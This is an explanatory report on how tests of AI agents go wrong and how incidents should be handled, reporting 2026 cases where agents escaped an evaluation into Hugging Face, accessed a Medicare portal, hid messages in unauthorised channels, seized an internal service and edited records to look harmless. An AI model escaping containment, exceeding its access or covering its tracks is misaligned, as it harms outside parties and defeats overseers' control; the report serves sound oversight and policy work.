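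Hard limits work at any speed and aren't affected by fatigue. A relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever the agent or the approver believes. But an action can stay within the limits and still make no sense. An agent could pump the only sample of a rare liquid down the drain without exceeding any limit on speed or pressure. Hard limits should prevent the physical dangers that engineers can predict, leaving people to judge the few irreversible actions where the right decision depends on context.

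The pump test needs no such approvals, because it uses cold water and the controller stops the pump before it can run dry. If the researchers later wanted the agent to run the pump dry until it broke, they would need a new authorisation. Pargeter and Abbey should approve that step separately, and the pump should stay off until both have answered.

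## What must happen when a test goes wrong?

In the pump test, meeting a stop condition ends the run and the permission for it. Somebody still has to check the pump, save the readings, tell the owner about any damage and decide whether to try again. Assigning these jobs before the test helps, because when something fails, the people running it will be short of facts and probably worried.

| Step | Who should be responsible | What commonly delays it |
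|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | The team running the test, with someone on call | Alarms that look like normal test activity |
| Stop the test | One named person who needs nobody's agreement | Reluctance to lose a run, or doubt about who may stop it |
| Make things safe | Engineers who know the affected system | Not knowing everything the agent touched |
| Preserve records | Someone who did not run the test | Clean-up that destroys evidence |
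| Notify those affected | A named senior manager with a deadline | Waiting for the full facts, or not knowing whom to call |
| Repair the damage | The tester pays, and the owner of the damaged system decides how | Disputes about the cause |
| Review from outside | A reviewer whose scope the testers do not set alone | Negotiations over scope and access to records |
| Decide whether to resume | Whoever authorised the test | Usually too little delay, because people want the results |

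Someone should copy the records while the engineers are making things safe, since restarting a machine or deleting a file can destroy evidence. If a person is in danger, protecting them comes before preserving evidence.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed first and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

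OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the company learned that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating the alert the next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

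OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, saved its data and closed the routes they knew about, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' message exchange. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

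Resuming on 7 July looks like the most damaging of these decisions. OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew about but did not yet understand what the agents' behaviour meant for containing them. Before a restart, someone should have to explain the cause and show that the monitoring would catch a repeat. Better monitoring was available, but the evaluation had run without the automatic reviewer that OpenAI used in its products. OpenAI later ran this reviewer on some of the incident's records and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions.

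Stopping the agents also took several days. OpenAI began ending the evaluation runs on 19 July and blocked the evaluation entirely the next day. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every job that used the main model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A developer needs a current list of every running copy to be sure it has stopped them all.

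OpenAI locked away the main model's files and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026), it also temporarily paused some of its other work on those models. This time it approved restarts job by job, with added network restrictions and monitoring.

METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published a 91-page outside review. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and that the review concentrates on how the agents worked together. This period excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and everything OpenAI did after 19 July. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's technical findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI. The outside reviewers could therefore explain a good deal about the agents but much less about why people at OpenAI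 did not stop them. OpenAI admits in its own report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A reviewer with a wider scope could have asked who saw those signals and what they did next.

### The Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face break-in, another OpenAI agent entered, without permission, a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent had been researching medical spending when it got into the portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia) and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the Australian government described the impact as minor.

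Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's models had accessed government websites "during internal training and evaluation", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) specifies that it happened during an evaluation. The agent's task was to look up statistics, not to test security, so safety rules that apply only to hacking tests would not have covered the incident.

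OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to search old runs. It notified the government on 10 September by emailing an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, collects security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability", so it probably looked like a routine tip about a website flaw. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month.

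Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". A two-line warning in August would have let Services Australia examine the portal a month earlier. Late notice also happens outside AI companies. Auditors found that Services Australia itself had reported 71% of its notifiable data breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

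The other testing incidents of 2026 had different delays.

| Incident | From the intrusion to the tester's discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Up to 8 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | About 3 months for the earliest | About 3 days |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 3 days | GitHub heard within about a week |

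The time in the first row runs from 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's fourth incident, from January, took more than six months to find. AISI found its incident fastest, because an alert reached its staff while the agents were still active. Developers who had to search old records took weeks or months.

### Records the agent cannot change

Investigators can reconstruct an incident only if the records are complete, and an agent under test may have the means and a reason to alter them. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the agent in AISI's test edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged its code. In OpenAI's incident, agents gained administrator access to a group of research machines, and an administrator can usually change or delete the data on them.

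The team should send each record immediately to a separate computer that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender edit or delete old ones. The agent must not have the password for that computer. The team should record network traffic from outside the sandbox, because an agent that controls its own machine can falsify what that machine reports. It should record actions as well as the model's reasoning, because the reasoning may not be available in full. AISI received only summaries of its agents' reasoning from the models' developers, and warned that the summaries might be less faithful than the full text.

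Lowenstein Sandler suggests checking which records would still exist after 90 days. This check is useful, but 90 days would have been too short for Anthropic's January incident, and OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. Keeping records for at least a year seems sensible, with private information removed or locked away where possible.

### Who has to be told by law?

Developers currently have much freedom over what to disclose. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and announced it the day after discovering its role. In another case, its agents used a German wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI classed this as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers had not intended, rather than a security incident. OpenAI discussed it publicly only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges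 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment in training and testing. It is writing a voluntary framework, which some safety researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) consider inadequate.

Older reporting duties cover specific fields. For research on people, the Common Rule requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others". Federal guidance suggests telling the ethics board within a week if the problem is a serious adverse event and within two weeks otherwise. "Others" can include bystanders, but the duty applies only to studies the rule covers.

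Companies must report serious automated-vehicle crashes to NHTSA within five days of learning about them. The duty applies if the automated system was operating at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting by arguing that the driver had taken over at the last moment or that another car was at fault.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t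 cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice counts serious cybersecurity breaches among these incidents and gives developers five days to report them. But the Act largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

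| Duty | Main trigger | Which 2026 testing incidents would it have caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Unanticipated problems in US research on people | New or greater risk in a covered study | None, since none was a covered study |
| US automated-vehicle crashes | A crash with the system recently in use | None |
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | Probably none |
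| EU AI Act and its code | Serious harm or, under the code, a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's break-ins |

The Medicare case also fell outside Australia's data-breach scheme, which protects personal information. In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case, including one to consider mandatory reporting with a deadline. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting that recommendation doesn't yet create a duty to report or set a start date.

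OpenAI has asked California to expand SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security and compromise confidential information. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face incident and perhaps the Medicare one, but not AISI's, in which the agents mainly deceived people and the tester was not a developer.

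A better trigger for reporting would be any unauthorised attempt by a system under test to break into an outsider's computer, deceive an outsider or change something an outsider owns. It should apply to evaluators as well as developers and shouldn't depend on proof of harm, which may take months to establish. A rule this broad could produce thousands of trivial reports, for instance when an agent scans a long list of addresses, so testers should be able to report harmless contacts together.

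### Asking about old tests

A client may need to know about a fault that an evaluator discovers long after the client's test. Suppose a hospital pays an evaluator to test its scheduling agent in May. In September, during another client's test, the evaluator learns that some of its own machines, which were supposed to be offline, were connected to the internet all spring. An ordinary contract may not require the evaluator to tell the hospital, because nobody accessed the hospital's data or passwords.

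The commentary in SC Media proposes two contract terms. The evaluator would have to notify every client whose runs used a seriously faulty configuration, even if another client's test revealed the fault. A client could also ask the evaluator to check whether the client's old runs used that configuration. The hospital might learn that 40 of its 200 runs had an open connection. It could then find out whether the agent had contacted anyone during those runs, or had looked up answers and got a score it didn't deserve.

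These checks are difficult if nobody prepared for them. Logs expire, engineers change settings without recording which runs used them, and the team that ran the test may not manage the machines. A contractual right gives the evaluator a reason to keep the necessary records from the start. The evaluator can answer the hospital without naming other clients. Smaller clients would benefit most from this right, because large AI developers often get this information through their relationships with evaluators.

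The right doesn't help if the evaluator never looks for faults, and it gives nothing to an outsider whom the agent attacked. The contract should therefore also specify who warns outsiders and require regular checks of the test environment. With those additions, the right seems well worth the modest effort of keeping records.

### Does blame discourage disclosure?

Public disclosure helps other testers find their own mistakes. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face about its agents, Anthropic might not have searched its own records.

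But disclosure can hurt the company that makes it. The Medicare notice led to a government taskforce, a parliamentary inquiry and unfavourable headlines about an incident that ministers called minor. Another company might conclude that it is safer not to search its old records, because it can't be blamed for incidents it doesn't find.

American aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the scheme does not protect them after crimes or accidents. Australia is considering a similar approach, in which companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing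 to prevent serious harm by AI systems.

It makes sense to protect those who quickly report a test that went wrong, as long as the protection doesn't excuse reckless testing or stop victims from suing. Hiding a mistake should carry a much heavier penalty than making it. Much of the criticism of OpenAI in Australia was about the delay in reporting, so reporting sooner would have spared the company some of it.

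Testers also have good reason to withhold some details temporarily, because a full account of an unrepaired flaw would help criminals. OpenAI privately reported the flaws to the maker of the affected software so that the maker could fix them. Testers can promptly announce that an incident happened and whom it affected, then publish the technical account after the repairs.

### Who pays for the harm?

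US federal rules do not generally require researchers to compensate people injured in a study. If the risk is more than minimal, the consent form must state whether compensation or medical treatment is available, but it may state that neither is. The form can't make participants give up their right to sue. Some universities and sponsors pay for treatment voluntarily. European Union countries must have a compensation system for clinical trials of medicines, but chatbot experiments usually don't count as such trials.

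A participant who becomes seriously distressed after a month with a manipulative chatbot may have to pay for therapy and then prove in court that the chatbot caused the distress. This would be hard to prove, especially if the participant was already unwell before the study. Sponsors could avoid most such disputes by promising in the consent form to pay for a set number of counselling sessions, whatever caused the distress.

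Bystanders have even less certainty, because they never signed an agreement on who will pay. No payment to a bystander in the 2026 testing incidents seems to be public. Payment is better organised for road tests, because states such as California require insurance before a test starts. Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death in Tempe, on undisclosed terms.

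Testers whose agents could reach outsiders should have insurance or set money aside before they begin. A small fixed payment for lost time would suit someone who spent a day checking a computer, because a lawsuit would cost far more than the claim is worth. Larger losses would need individual assessment. A fine paid to a government doesn't replace either kind of payment, because the person who was harmed may not receive any of it.
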